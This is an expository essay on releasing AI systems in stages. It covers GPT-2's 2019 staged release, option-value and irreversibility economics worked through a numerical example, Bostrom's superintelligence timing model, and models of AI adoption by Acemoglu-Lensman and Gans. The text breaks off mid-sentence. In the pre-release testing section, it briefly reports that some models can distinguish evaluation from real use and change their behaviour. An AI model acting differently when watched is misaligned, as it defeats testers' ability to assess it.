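# Releasing AI Systems in Stages When Failure Is Costly and Uncertain

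## The decision to release a system whose risks are not yet known

Staged deployment means releasing an AI system to a limited set of users, or for a limited set of uses, and deciding at each step whether to widen access. Software engineers do something similar with ordinary programs in a canary release, where the operator routes a small percentage of traffic to the new version and leaves the rest on the old one. *Towards Enterprise-Ready AI Deployments* (2019) applies this method to AI models in business applications. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) calls the same idea phased deployment and warns that such strategies are complex and expensive to run. The European Union has since included phased access among the safety mitigations in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Access begins with registered users and widens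 after successful monitoring.

Developers release AI systems in stages because they must decide whether to release them without knowing all the risks. A finished system may be useful to many people but have a flaw that nobody has found, or allow a misuse that nobody has thought of. Holding it back would deny people its benefits, but releasing it risks harm, and the developer may be unable to take it back by the time the harm appears.

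A stage is a period in which the developer holds access at a fixed scale. A gate is the decision, made between two stages, to widen access, leave it unchanged or withdraw the system. Companies that sign the European code face a comparable decision before release. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they must judge whether the risks they have identified are acceptable before going further, and reduce them first if they are not.

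Exposure is how much use a system gets in a stage, counted in users, uses or hours. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists several measures of scale: end users, copies of an AI agent running at one time, calls to the model per day, and applications built on it. The choice of unit matters because a hundred customers whose agents run day and night can use a system more than a hundred thousand people who each ask one question a week.

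A failure is an event in which the system causes harm in use, whether through malfunction or misuse. A flaw is the weakness behind the failure, and a system can have one for months before it causes harm. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines harm broadly, as damage or loss to people, property and the environment, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm.

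Reversal cost is the cost of withdrawing a system after release, including harm that continues after the withdrawal. It depends heavily on the form of the release. Gipiškis and colleagues note that a developer running the system on its own servers can update or shut down every copy with little disruption. Once a developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it loses this ability because anyone may keep a copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which favours a tiered approach to open weights, describes the resulting access as permanent and widely distributed, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the spread of risk from released weights as irreversible. Even a hosted system leaves behind businesses that depended on it and the text or code it produced. Where withdrawal is possible, the developer has an exit option, which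 is the ability, but not the duty, to withdraw the system after release at a known or estimated reversal cost.

### Delay, testing and restricted access

Several other practices keep a system from the general public for a time and are easily confused with staged deployment. One is a plain delay, in which nobody outside the developer uses the system. Exposure is then zero, and the developer learns only from its own work or from events elsewhere.

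Pre-release testing produces evidence about a system, but the testers choose what to try, and they try far less than a large public will. Tests before deployment do not always predict real-world behaviour, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an international assessment of AI risks. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the same assessment, gives as one reason that some models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour. Releasing the system to some real users first reduces this difficulty but does not remove it, because the first users may not resemble the later ones. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, therefore recommends that a neutral board, rather than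 the developer, decide who receives early access. Such a board would also reassure auditors who might fear losing their access after an unflattering finding.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, describe "structured access", in which a company offers a model only through an interface on its own servers, so that it can screen customers and cut them off if necessary. A company can keep this arrangement permanently, whereas a developer using staged deployment may well start with it but intends to widen access if the evidence allows.

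A staged release needs more than a timetable. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges releases on a scale from fully closed to fully open, and describes gradual release as happening over a predetermined amount of time. If access widens on schedule whatever a stage has shown, the developer has spread out the release but has not used the stages to decide whether to continue. A stage can also end before the developer wants it to. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, ahead of a planned release of the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

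### GPT-2 in 2019

According to Schuett and colleagues, OpenAI coined the term "staged release" when it released GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold the full model, the dataset and the training code. It released a technical paper and a much smaller version with 124 million parameters (first reported as 117 million). OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce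 the model without its help, and hoped mainly to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time for a discussion.

In May OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters and shared the two larger versions (774 million and 1.5 billion) with partners in AI and security research. When deciding what to release, it considered how easily different users could generate coherent text with each size, how the models were observed being used, and what experts inferred about uses it could not observe. It also considered the demand for beneficial uses and how soon others were likely to publish something similar.

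The 774-million-parameter version followed in August. By then, researchers at Cornell University had found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. Automatic detectors had accuracies in the low to mid 90s, but OpenAI thought a detector would probably need at least 99.9 percent accuracy in actual use. OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version gave it reason not to. Its announcement did not specify how much malicious use would be enough to stop the release.

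OpenAI published the full model in November, nine months after the first announcement. The Cornell researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of its text, which scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason for release. But a group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, and OpenAI's detector caught only about 95 percent of the full model's output. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse so far, but conceded that it could not be aware of all threats.

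Most of this evidence did not depend on the public stages. The Cornell surveys, the Middlebury experiments and the work on detection required access to the models, which partners could have had under agreement without any public release. Public release could add evidence of real-world misuse, but OpenAI was poorly placed to collect it. People ran the models on their own machines, so nobody could measure how much people used them. An absence of reports is therefore weaker evidence that misuse was rare than it would be for a hosted system, whose operator can inspect how people use it.

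GPT-2 also fits the definition of staged deployment only loosely. Anyone could download the smallest version from the first day, and OpenAI increased the model's capability at each stage rather than the number of people with access. OpenAI could decide whether to publish the next size, but it could not withdraw what it had already released. The stages gave time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, which *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* takes to have been their purpose.

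MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some AI researchers considered OpenAI's approach a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but objected that the company had hinted at dangers without backing them up. By 2026, developers commonly limited initial access to frontier models, the most capable of their time.

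### The running example

A small numerical model shows what a developer gains or loses by each course of action. The running example is a developer with one finished system and two periods in which people could use it. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b | benefit per period at full release | 1 |
| d | harm per period at full release, if the system is flawed | 10 |
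| μ | prior probability that the system is flawed | 8 percent |
| δ | discount factor from one period to the next | 0.9 |
| x | scale of release, from 0 (none) to 1 (full) | the developer chooses |
| k | reversal cost | depends on the form of release |

A prior probability is the probability that the developer assigns before some piece of evidence arrives, and a posterior probability is the one it should hold afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them. For a flaw and a warning sign, it reads:

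P(flaw | warning) = μ × P(warning | flaw) / [μ × P(warning | flaw) + (1 − μ) × P(warning | no flaw)]

Suppose a test raises a warning for 75 percent of flawed systems and 10 percent of sound ones. Out of 1,000 systems like the one in the example, 80 have a flaw, and the test raises a warning for 60 of them. It also raises a warning for 92 of the 920 sound systems. Since 60 of the 152 warnings are correct, a warning increases the probability of a flaw from 8 percent to about 39 percent. The system is still more likely to be sound than flawed, because sound systems are so much more common. If the test raises no warning, the probability of a flaw falls to 20 in 848, or about 2.4 percent.

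The probability μ concerns whether a flaw exists, while the hazard rate describes how soon the flaw leads to a failure. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a failure happens now, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate of 2 percent a month, the chance of getting through a year without a failure is 0.98^12, or about 78 percent. The chance of a failure within the year is therefore about 22 percent, slightly less than the 24 percent from adding up the months, because a first failure can happen only once. For an AI system, the rate will usually depend on exposure. If each use carries the same small risk, doubling the number of uses per month roughly doubles the monthly hazard rate.

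The running example leaves this timing aside and lets a flawed system do harm steadily, at 10 per period. The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With probability 92 percent the system is sound, and a period of full release yields 1. With probability 8 percent it is flawed, and the same period yields the benefit of 1 less the harm of 10, which makes −9. The expected value is

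0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × (−9) = 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.2,

or more briefly b − μd = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Not releasing yields 0. A developer that looks only at expected value therefore releases the system, although the sum is fairly sensitive to μ. At a probability of 10 percent, which is b divided by d, benefit and expected harm cancel out. After the warning in the test above, with the probability at 39 percent, one period of full release would be worth about −2.9, and the same developer would keep the system back.

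The simplest assumption is that benefit and harm both grow in proportion to the scale of release, x, so a period at scale x is worth 0.2x. A trial with a tenth of the users is then worth 0.02, which is 0.18 less than a full release. Under this assumption there is never a reason for a small first stage, because if release has any positive value, full release has the most.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit or harm in the second period counts for nine-tenths of the same amount in the first. The sum is the same whether the discount applies because people prefer benefits sooner or because there is a 10 percent chance each period that something better replaces the system and ends its usefulness. Full release in both periods is then worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38. A developer that waits one period, learns nothing and then releases fully gets only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

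These sums omit the reversal cost k, so a hosted system that the developer can switch off within the hour and a set of weights that it can never recall both come out at 0.2. They also hold the 8 percent fixed, as though the developer could learn nothing before release that would change it. Waiting therefore looks like pure loss, and the value of keeping the choice open, the option value, is left out. Finally, setting the value of not releasing at 0 assumes that nothing happens if this developer holds back, when others may be about to release similar systems. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and if one of them had been about to publish its own version, withholding the original would have prevented little.

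## Irreversibility and the value of waiting

In the calculations so far, a developer that waits gives up a period of benefit and gains nothing. Waiting can be worth something if the developer cannot take the system back after release and will know more about it later. Economists first studied this combination in decisions about wild land. A company that leaves a forest standing this year can still clear it next year, but it cannot undo the clearing once it is done. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, showed that when more information is coming, the expected benefits of an irreversible act must exceed its expected costs by at least the value of waiting and then deciding with that information.

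Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". The assumption fits a danger that outside researchers will discover by studying similar systems, but not one that appears only when people use the system.

Suppose that the developer in the running example cannot withdraw the system, and that it will know after one period whether the system is flawed. Full release now commits it to both periods and is worth 0.38, as before. If it waits, there is a 92 percent chance that it will find the system sound and release it for a benefit of 1. Otherwise it will withhold the system and get 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.828, which is 0.448 more than release now.

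By waiting, the developer gives up a first period worth 0.2 but avoids an 8 percent chance of losing 9 in the second period. Avoiding that risk is worth 0.9 × 0.08 × 9 = 0.648 after discounting, so waiting is better by 0.448. Releasing now is therefore the wrong choice, even though its expected value is positive.

The same comparison gives a new limit on the acceptable probability of a flaw. The developer should release at any probability below 10 percent if no further information is expected. When information is expected, the gain forgone by waiting exceeds the loss avoided only if the probability is below 1/18.1, or about 5.5 percent. Immediate release is therefore right only if the benefit of a period is at least 1.81 times the expected harm.

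Two periods is also a short life for a system. If the system could be used indefinitely, the avoided loss would rise to 6.48, while the loss from waiting one period would still be 0.2.

The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. In the example it is 0.648, the difference between the value of waiting with information (0.828) and the value of waiting without it (0.18). According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and learning together. A developer would have no reason to wait if it knew the system was sound, could withdraw it without loss, or expected to learn nothing.

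Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. The value of information is only 0.448 here, because a developer that expected no information would release at once (worth 0.38) rather than wait (worth 0.18). Hanemann also warns that some conclusions change when the choice is not all-or-nothing, but they hold in the running example because benefit and harm are proportional to scale. An irreversible release to a tenth of users now, with the rest waiting for the answer, is worth 0.1 × 0.38 + 0.9 × 0.828, or about 0.783. Delaying release to everyone is worth 0.828, so a small first stage is not worthwhile if the information will arrive without it.

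### The bad news principle

The gap doesn't depend on how well a sound system performs in the second period, because the developer collects that benefit whether it releases now or waits. If a sound system were worth 3 in the second period instead of 1, releasing now would be worth 2.036 and waiting 2.484, still a gap of 0.448. But if a flawed system did harm of 20 in the second period instead of 10, the gap would grow to 1.168.

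Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, identified this asymmetry in business investment, which economists call the bad news principle. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains that for a given current return, the willingness to invest now depends only on how bad the possible bad news is, not on how good the good news might be. In the working-paper version, Bernanke (1980) gives the rule that a firm should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that new information will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the running example, the cost of delay is 0.2, the probability is 8 percent and the mistake costs 8.1 after discounting.

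The value an AI system will eventually have is as much a reason to wait as to release it early, provided the later benefits will still be available. Benefits available only now do favor early release, because waiting would forfeit them. Bernanke concludes that expected value alone is an unreliable guide to when to invest. It can be right to make an investment with a small positive expected value immediately, and to postpone one with a very large expected value because new information may soon reveal a serious mistake.

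He uses an urn of marbles to show why the amount of earlier evidence matters. An investor estimates the chance of an unfavourable outcome as the share of black marbles in the urn, and adds one marble for each new observation. Both 2 black marbles in 25 and 8 in 100 give an estimate of 8 percent. After one more unfavourable outcome, the first estimate rises to 11.5 percent and the second to only 8.9 percent. The investor with the smaller urn learns more from the next observation, and so has more reason to wait for it. A developer with a new kind of system that has almost no record is in a similar position.

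### The threshold when value keeps changing

In the running example, the uncertainty disappears all at once. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel (1986), and later Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), studied projects whose value keeps changing. Waiting is valuable here too, because the firm can delay investing and cannot recover the money once it has spent it. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck attributes both features to most investment.

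Suppose a firm can pay a fixed cost I at any time for a project currently worth V. This value changes randomly, with volatility σ per year. The interest rate is r, and q is the yearly return that the project pays to its owner, as a share of V, which the firm misses while it waits. The firm should invest when V reaches

V* = [β / (β − 1)] × I,

where

β = 1/2 − (r − q)/σ² + √{[(r − q)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}.

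The right to invest later is worth A × V^β for some constant A. At the threshold, this right must be worth as much as investing immediately, so A × V*^β = V* − I. Economists call this value matching, and it holds for any threshold the firm might choose. The best threshold also satisfies smooth pasting, which means that a small change in V changes both sides equally, so β × A × V*^(β − 1) = 1. Combining the two conditions gives V*/β = V* − I, and hence the rule.

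If r and q are both 4 percent and the volatility σ is 20 percent, β and the factor β/(β − 1) are both 2. The firm should then wait until the project is worth twice its cost, whereas under the ordinary expected-value test it would invest as soon as the project was worth slightly more than its cost. If σ is 40 percent, the factor rises to about 3.7. If σ stays at 20 percent but the project pays 8 percent a year, delay costs more and the factor falls to about 1.4.

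Maoz connects this rule with the bad news principle, using a version in which profits rise or fall one step at a time. A firm does better to invest now than to wait for the next rise if the profits it would earn in the meantime exceed what it would save by paying the entry cost later. A tax or price ceiling that affects only very high profits therefore lowers the project's value but doesn't change the point at which the firm should enter.

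*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) addresses some confusion about how this option value relates to the older quasi-option value. In the running example, the right to wait is worth 0.828. Quasi-option value is the part of this that comes from information, 0.648.

AI releases also need a margin above break-even, which grows with how much the developer might still learn and shrinks with the cost of delay. But the factor of 2 does not apply to them directly. An oil company can estimate σ from years of prices, while a developer has no comparable data on the dangers of a new AI system. A flaw is also either there or not, and the developer's estimate of its probability may stay at 8 percent for months and then change in a day.

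### When information does not favour waiting

The prospect of better information can favour either a smaller or a larger first release, and Larry Epstein (1980) gave conditions for each. Let x be the scale of the first release, p the probability of a flaw after the information has arrived, and J the value of the best choice then available. The derivative ∂J/∂x is the rate at which this later value changes as the first release gets larger. Better information favours a smaller first release if ∂J/∂x is concave in p (its graph bends downwards) and a larger one if it is convex (its graph bends upwards). If it is neither, the effect can go either way.

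When the developer cannot withdraw the system, ∂J/∂x is the smaller of 0 and 1 − 10p. It is zero up to a probability of 10 percent and falls after that, so it is concave in p. Without information, p stays at 8 percent and a larger first release has no effect on later choices. With full information, p becomes 1 in 8 percent of cases, and in those cases the developer cannot avoid a loss of 9. The discounted average is −0.648, equal in size to the avoided loss calculated earlier.

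Now suppose that the developer can withdraw at no cost, but hospitals must begin using the system in the first period to be ready for it in the second. A larger first release then makes a larger second one possible, and ∂J/∂x is the greater of 0 and 1 − 10p, which is convex. If the probability of a flaw is 12 percent, each period of release has an expected value of −0.2. A developer that expected no further information would never release. But if it will learn after the first period whether the system is flawed, it should release now, because the expected value of doing so is −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.592. The coming information is therefore a reason to start. Many AI releases combine features of both cases, because harm may be permanent and users also need time to prepare. Economic theory does not determine in general which effect is larger.

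The case for waiting also fails, more simply, when the developer learns nothing by waiting. Bernanke notes that uncertainty gives no reason to delay if it is unlikely to shrink soon. Suppose the truth comes out after one period with probability s, and otherwise the developer releases at 8 percent as before. Waiting is then worth 0.18 + 0.648s, which exceeds 0.38 only if s is above about 31 percent.

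Waiting can be worthwhile even when the information it brings is imperfect. If the result of the imperfect test described earlier takes one period to arrive, waiting for it is worth about 0.583, still well above 0.38. The developer therefore needs to say what it expects to learn and by when, because the mere possibility of knowing more later would justify waiting forever.

### The objection that delay is irreversible too

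Some people who could have benefited from a system will die or suffer before they get it. The objection to waiting runs as follows:

Premise 1: People die and suffer while a beneficial system is held back.

Premise 2: The system would prevent a substantial part of this.

Premise 3: Nobody can make up the loss later to those who have died.

Premise 4: These losses count on the same scale as the harm from a failure.

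Premise 5: Waiting removes too little risk to make up for them.

Conclusion: The system should be released now, or after a short delay.

The first three premises are compatible with the theory of waiting. The OECD itself notes that benefit streams, like costs, can be irreversible. In the running example, the second period never makes up for the benefit lost in the first, so the 0.2 is already an irreversible loss. The objection is that 0.2 may be much too small. If the first-period benefit were above 1.448 instead of 1, immediate release would be right even though the truth would be known a period later.

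*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies the argument to AI that far exceeds human abilities. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy whenever the chance that it kills everyone was below about 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is roughly 40.

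When launch can wait, the question becomes how fast the danger falls. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before launch (1/40), m₁ the risk after a successful one (1/1,400), and p₀ the present chance of catastrophe, which falls at a continuous rate r through safety work. Bostrom's best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. It produces these delays:

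| Chance of catastrophe now | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The longest delays are recommended when progress is moderate, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. Launch can still be very risky after the recommended delay, with a 19 percent chance of killing everyone in the case where the delay is 9.4 years. Discounting future years at 3 percent lengthens that delay to about 11 years, because most of the gain from launching lies centuries ahead.

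Bostrom's mortality figure probably makes short delays look more harmful than they are. He uses a constant 2.5 percent annual risk of death, which gives the right average remaining lifespan of 40 years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76 percent of the world's population, because the risk is low for most people now and rises as they age. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, another year of waiting must remove about 1.9 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile at the constant rate, but only about 0.5 at the current death rate.

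### What the value of information adds

Defenders of delay can accept that people will die because of it and still reject premise 5. Waiting allows steady progress in safety, and it may also reveal whether a particular system is dangerous. Bostrom includes this second benefit in a later version of his model. The chance of catastrophe starts at one of seven levels from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely, and the decision-maker does not know which. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, the system undergoes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. This does better than the best policy without tests, but only by a small percentage, which Bostrom attributes partly to the tests being infrequent and insensitive.

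How long a delay the information can justify depends on what people can do after bad news. Suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and testing could show whether it would, but nobody could repair a dangerous system. Launching now gives an expected 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years of life per person. Perfect knowledge would prevent the deaths in the other 20 percent of cases, but on Bostrom's assumptions people would then live only their ordinary 40 years, which adds 8 years to the average. That gain justifies a wait of about three and a half months at his constant death rate, or about a year at the current death rate. If the test also allowed developers to repair the flaw, a year's delay would raise the expectation to about 1,366 years, and waiting would clearly be right. So someone who counts only the lives of existing people and wants a long pause has to expect that developers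 will use it to repair dangerous systems as well as detect them.

This calculation depends heavily on premise 4, which treats extinction as the loss of about 40 years for each person alive and gives no weight to anyone born later. If later generations count, a mistaken launch destroys far more, and it can be worth waiting much longer for information. Bostrom acknowledges that his earlier work found very long delays could be best on such a view. Even then, the conclusion depends on how dangerous it is to wait. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk of launch against other dangers that build up during the delay, and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational.

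In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and measures people's interests almost entirely by the length and quality of their lives. He argues that most people would not accept a large chance of universal death in exchange for living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and Bostrom does not discuss consent. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he was working out the implications of one moral view, which he would not endorse as the whole truth. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means the 97 percent figure cannot by itself justify a launch.

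The two sides also need different assumptions about delay. Those who want an early launch must assume that the risk is already low or that further waiting would hardly reduce it. They must also assume that the benefits would arrive soon after launch, since otherwise few people would die because of a short delay. Those who want to wait must assume that the time would produce safety work or evidence, that decision-makers would act on it, and that the delay would end. Bostrom notes that a pause could fail by coming too early to be useful, moving the work to less careful developers, letting hardware and algorithms improve so far that AI advances explosively once the pause ends, or becoming permanent.

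For these reasons he favours reaching the capability quickly and pausing just before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. In his models the pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. He expects the risk to fall fastest in the first weeks or months, but no one has yet had such a system to test, so that rate of progress is also an assumption.

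## Learning by waiting and learning by deploying

The value of waiting calculated so far depends on learning by waiting, in which information about a system's dangers arrives over time, regardless of how widely the system is released. In learning by deploying, the information arrives only through use, and wider use brings it faster. Economists who study the pace of AI adoption use mostly the same theory of irreversible decisions, but some advise going slowly and others advise speeding up, mainly because they disagree about which kind of learning applies.

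### Waiting for a disaster that may not come

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes learning by waiting. In its model, the economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. With probability μ, the new technology will turn out to have many harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks, which the paper calls a disaster. The disaster damages every sector using the technology at the time, in proportion to the technology's quality, because people can do more harm by misusing a better tool. Each of these sectors then returns to the old technology if it can, but with probability η it is stuck with the new one. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to give up chatbots even after it is clear that pupils learn less.

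If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant hazard rate λ. As long as nothing happens, a disaster looks less and less likely, and its probability changes at the rate

μ′ = −λμ(1 − μ).

Suppose that μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 5 percent a year, so that a disaster takes 20 years on average if one is coming. Of 1,000 such technologies, 200 are heading for a disaster. After 20 years, about 126 of them have had it, which leaves 74 among the 874 technologies that have not had one. For a technology that has gone 20 years without a disaster, waiting alone has therefore lowered the probability that one is coming to 8.4 percent.

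A planner who wants the best result for society should let sector i adopt the new technology when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d_i − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Here Q_O and Q_N are the qualities of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and d_i is the damage it would do there per unit of quality. The left side is the extra output the sector gets this year by switching. On the right, μλ is the chance per year that a disaster strikes, and η is the chance that the sector cannot then switch back. The bracket is what the sector loses if it is stuck, which is the old output it would otherwise have had from then on, plus the amount by which damage exceeds new output. Dividing by ρ − g converts a yearly amount that grows at rate g into its present value.

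In their quantitative example, Acemoglu and Lensman set α to 1, η to one half, the discount rate to 4 percent and the growth of the old technology to 2 percent. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The two technologies start equally good, and the new one grows at either 2.6 or 3.8 percent a year. After 40 years without a disaster at the lower rate, the new technology produces 27 percent more than the old. If damage would be three times output, the right side of the condition is 19 percent of old output, which is less than the 27 percent gain, so the sector should switch. A sector where damage would be five times output should wait a little longer, because the right side is then 34 percent.

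Applying the condition to every sector gives the following path, provided no disaster has occurred:

| Year | Probability of a disaster to come | Sectors using it, growth 2.6% | Sectors using it, growth 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | none | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | all | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | all | all |

Adoption is gradual because the least dangerous sectors meet the condition first. It accelerates because the greatest damage worth risking is roughly proportional to 1/μ. Once μ is small, it halves about every 14 years, which roughly doubles the damage the planner can accept. If the sectors differed in potential gains instead of potential harm, learning would tend to make adoption slow down over time.

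The paper's most surprising result, shown in the last two columns, is that the faster-growing technology should be adopted slightly earlier but used in fewer sectors by year 30. It starts earlier because it overtakes the old technology sooner. Fewer sectors should use it because the possible damage grows with its quality, and because delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefit lies far in the future. At 2.6 percent growth, a year's output is about 1.4 percent of the present value of all future output, and at 3.8 percent growth it is only 0.2 percent. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero.

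This result holds only where the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. In sectors where the damage would be smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth should mean faster adoption. The delay also depends on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back, η and the right side of the condition would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman describe the uncertainty about all these parameters as huge, so the 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts.

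The most questionable assumption is that people can learn that a technology is safe while nobody is using it. At the lower growth rate, no sector should use the technology for the first 18 years, yet during that time the probability of a disaster falls from 20 to about 9 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made learning independent of adoption for simplicity, and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also accept that people might learn more from early use, and leave experiments in a few sectors to future work. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a Marginal Revolution blog post about an earlier version of the paper, welcomed the analysis but objected that early adoption may help people learn, especially if it is selective.

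### When only use reveals the danger

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, builds his argument on that objection. He argues that if people can discover harms only by using AI, the need to learn is generally a reason to adopt it faster, especially if they can reverse adoption. He calls this kind of learning "learning by doing" and the kind that Acemoglu and Lensman assume "lab learning".

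The draft of the paper, Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, contains a model with the same structure as the running example. A developer releases the system at scale x in the first period. If the system is flawed, an alarm sounds before the second period with probability x, so a release to everyone is certain to reveal the flaw and a release to a tenth of users reveals it one time in ten. There are no false alarms. Silence is therefore good news, and the probability of a flaw after a silent first period is

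μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ].

Suppose first that the developer can withdraw the system without loss. At the usual 8 percent chance that the system is unsound, a wider release brings more benefit and more information, so the developer should release to everyone. The first period is worth 0.2. In the second, the system has a 92 percent chance of being sound and yielding 1, and otherwise the developer withdraws it. The total is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.92 = 1.028, compared with 0.38 when nobody learns anything.

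If the probability of a flaw is 15 percent, full release loses 0.5 in the first period, and without learning the developer would never release. But the loss buys an 85 percent chance of a sound system in the second period, so the total is −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.265. Full release remains worthwhile up to

μ = (1 + δ)b / (d + δb) = 1.9/10.9,

or 17.4 percent. Above that the developer should not release at all.

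A cautious trial would be useless here because its result could not change the developer's decision. If the probability of a flaw is 15 percent, a release to a fifth of users has an expected loss of 0.1. If no alarm follows, the probability falls only to about 12.4 percent, which is still above the break-even level of 10 percent, so the developer would stop whether or not an alarm occurred. When withdrawal causes no loss and the chance of an alarm is proportional to the scale of the release, the best choice is to release to everyone or to no one.

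Now suppose that the developer cannot take the system back from anyone who has it. After an alarm it can still refuse to extend the release, but the share x of users already exposed will suffer the harm in the second period too. A first release at scale x is worth

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x),

as long as a silent first period would justify full release. The first term is the value of releasing to a share x now and to everyone later, with no learning. The second is the value of the alarm. It contains the product x(1 − x) because the alarm sounds with probability x and protects only the share 1 − x who do not yet have the system. When nobody has it, there is no alarm, and when everybody has it, there is nobody left to protect. This is one reason for a partial release: the developer must expose some people to learn anything, and keep others back to be able to use what it learns.

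The best scale is

x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / [2δμ(d − b)],

limited to the range from 0 to 1. At 8 percent this gives a release to 65 percent of users, worth 0.457, compared with 0.38 for full release and 0.18 for waiting a period and learning nothing. At 11 percent the best scale is 44 percent. That release is worth only 0.086, but the alternative is to hold the system back for good and get nothing.

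The developer should release to everyone at probabilities up to 5.5 percent, the same limit as when the developer learns the truth just by waiting. When almost everyone already has the system, a flaw is almost certain to come out, so withholding it from the last few users gives up the same benefit and avoids the same loss as in that case. The value of the best partial release falls to zero at a probability of about 11.8 percent. The best scale of release drops abruptly there, from 41 percent of users just below the limit to none just above it, because the developer would learn too little from a very small release.

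Some of the draft's formulas disagree with its own model. In the limit for free withdrawal, it prints d − δb where the algebra gives d + δb, an error that would raise the limit from 17.4 percent to 20.9. Its formula for the partial release gives 87 percent of users instead of 65. It also wrongly puts the upper limit for irreversible release at 14.1 percent because it never compares a partial release with no release. These errors change the numbers but not the direction of the argument.

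The two kinds of learning lead to the following choices in the running example, with expected values in brackets. Under learning by waiting, the developer again discovers the truth after one period.

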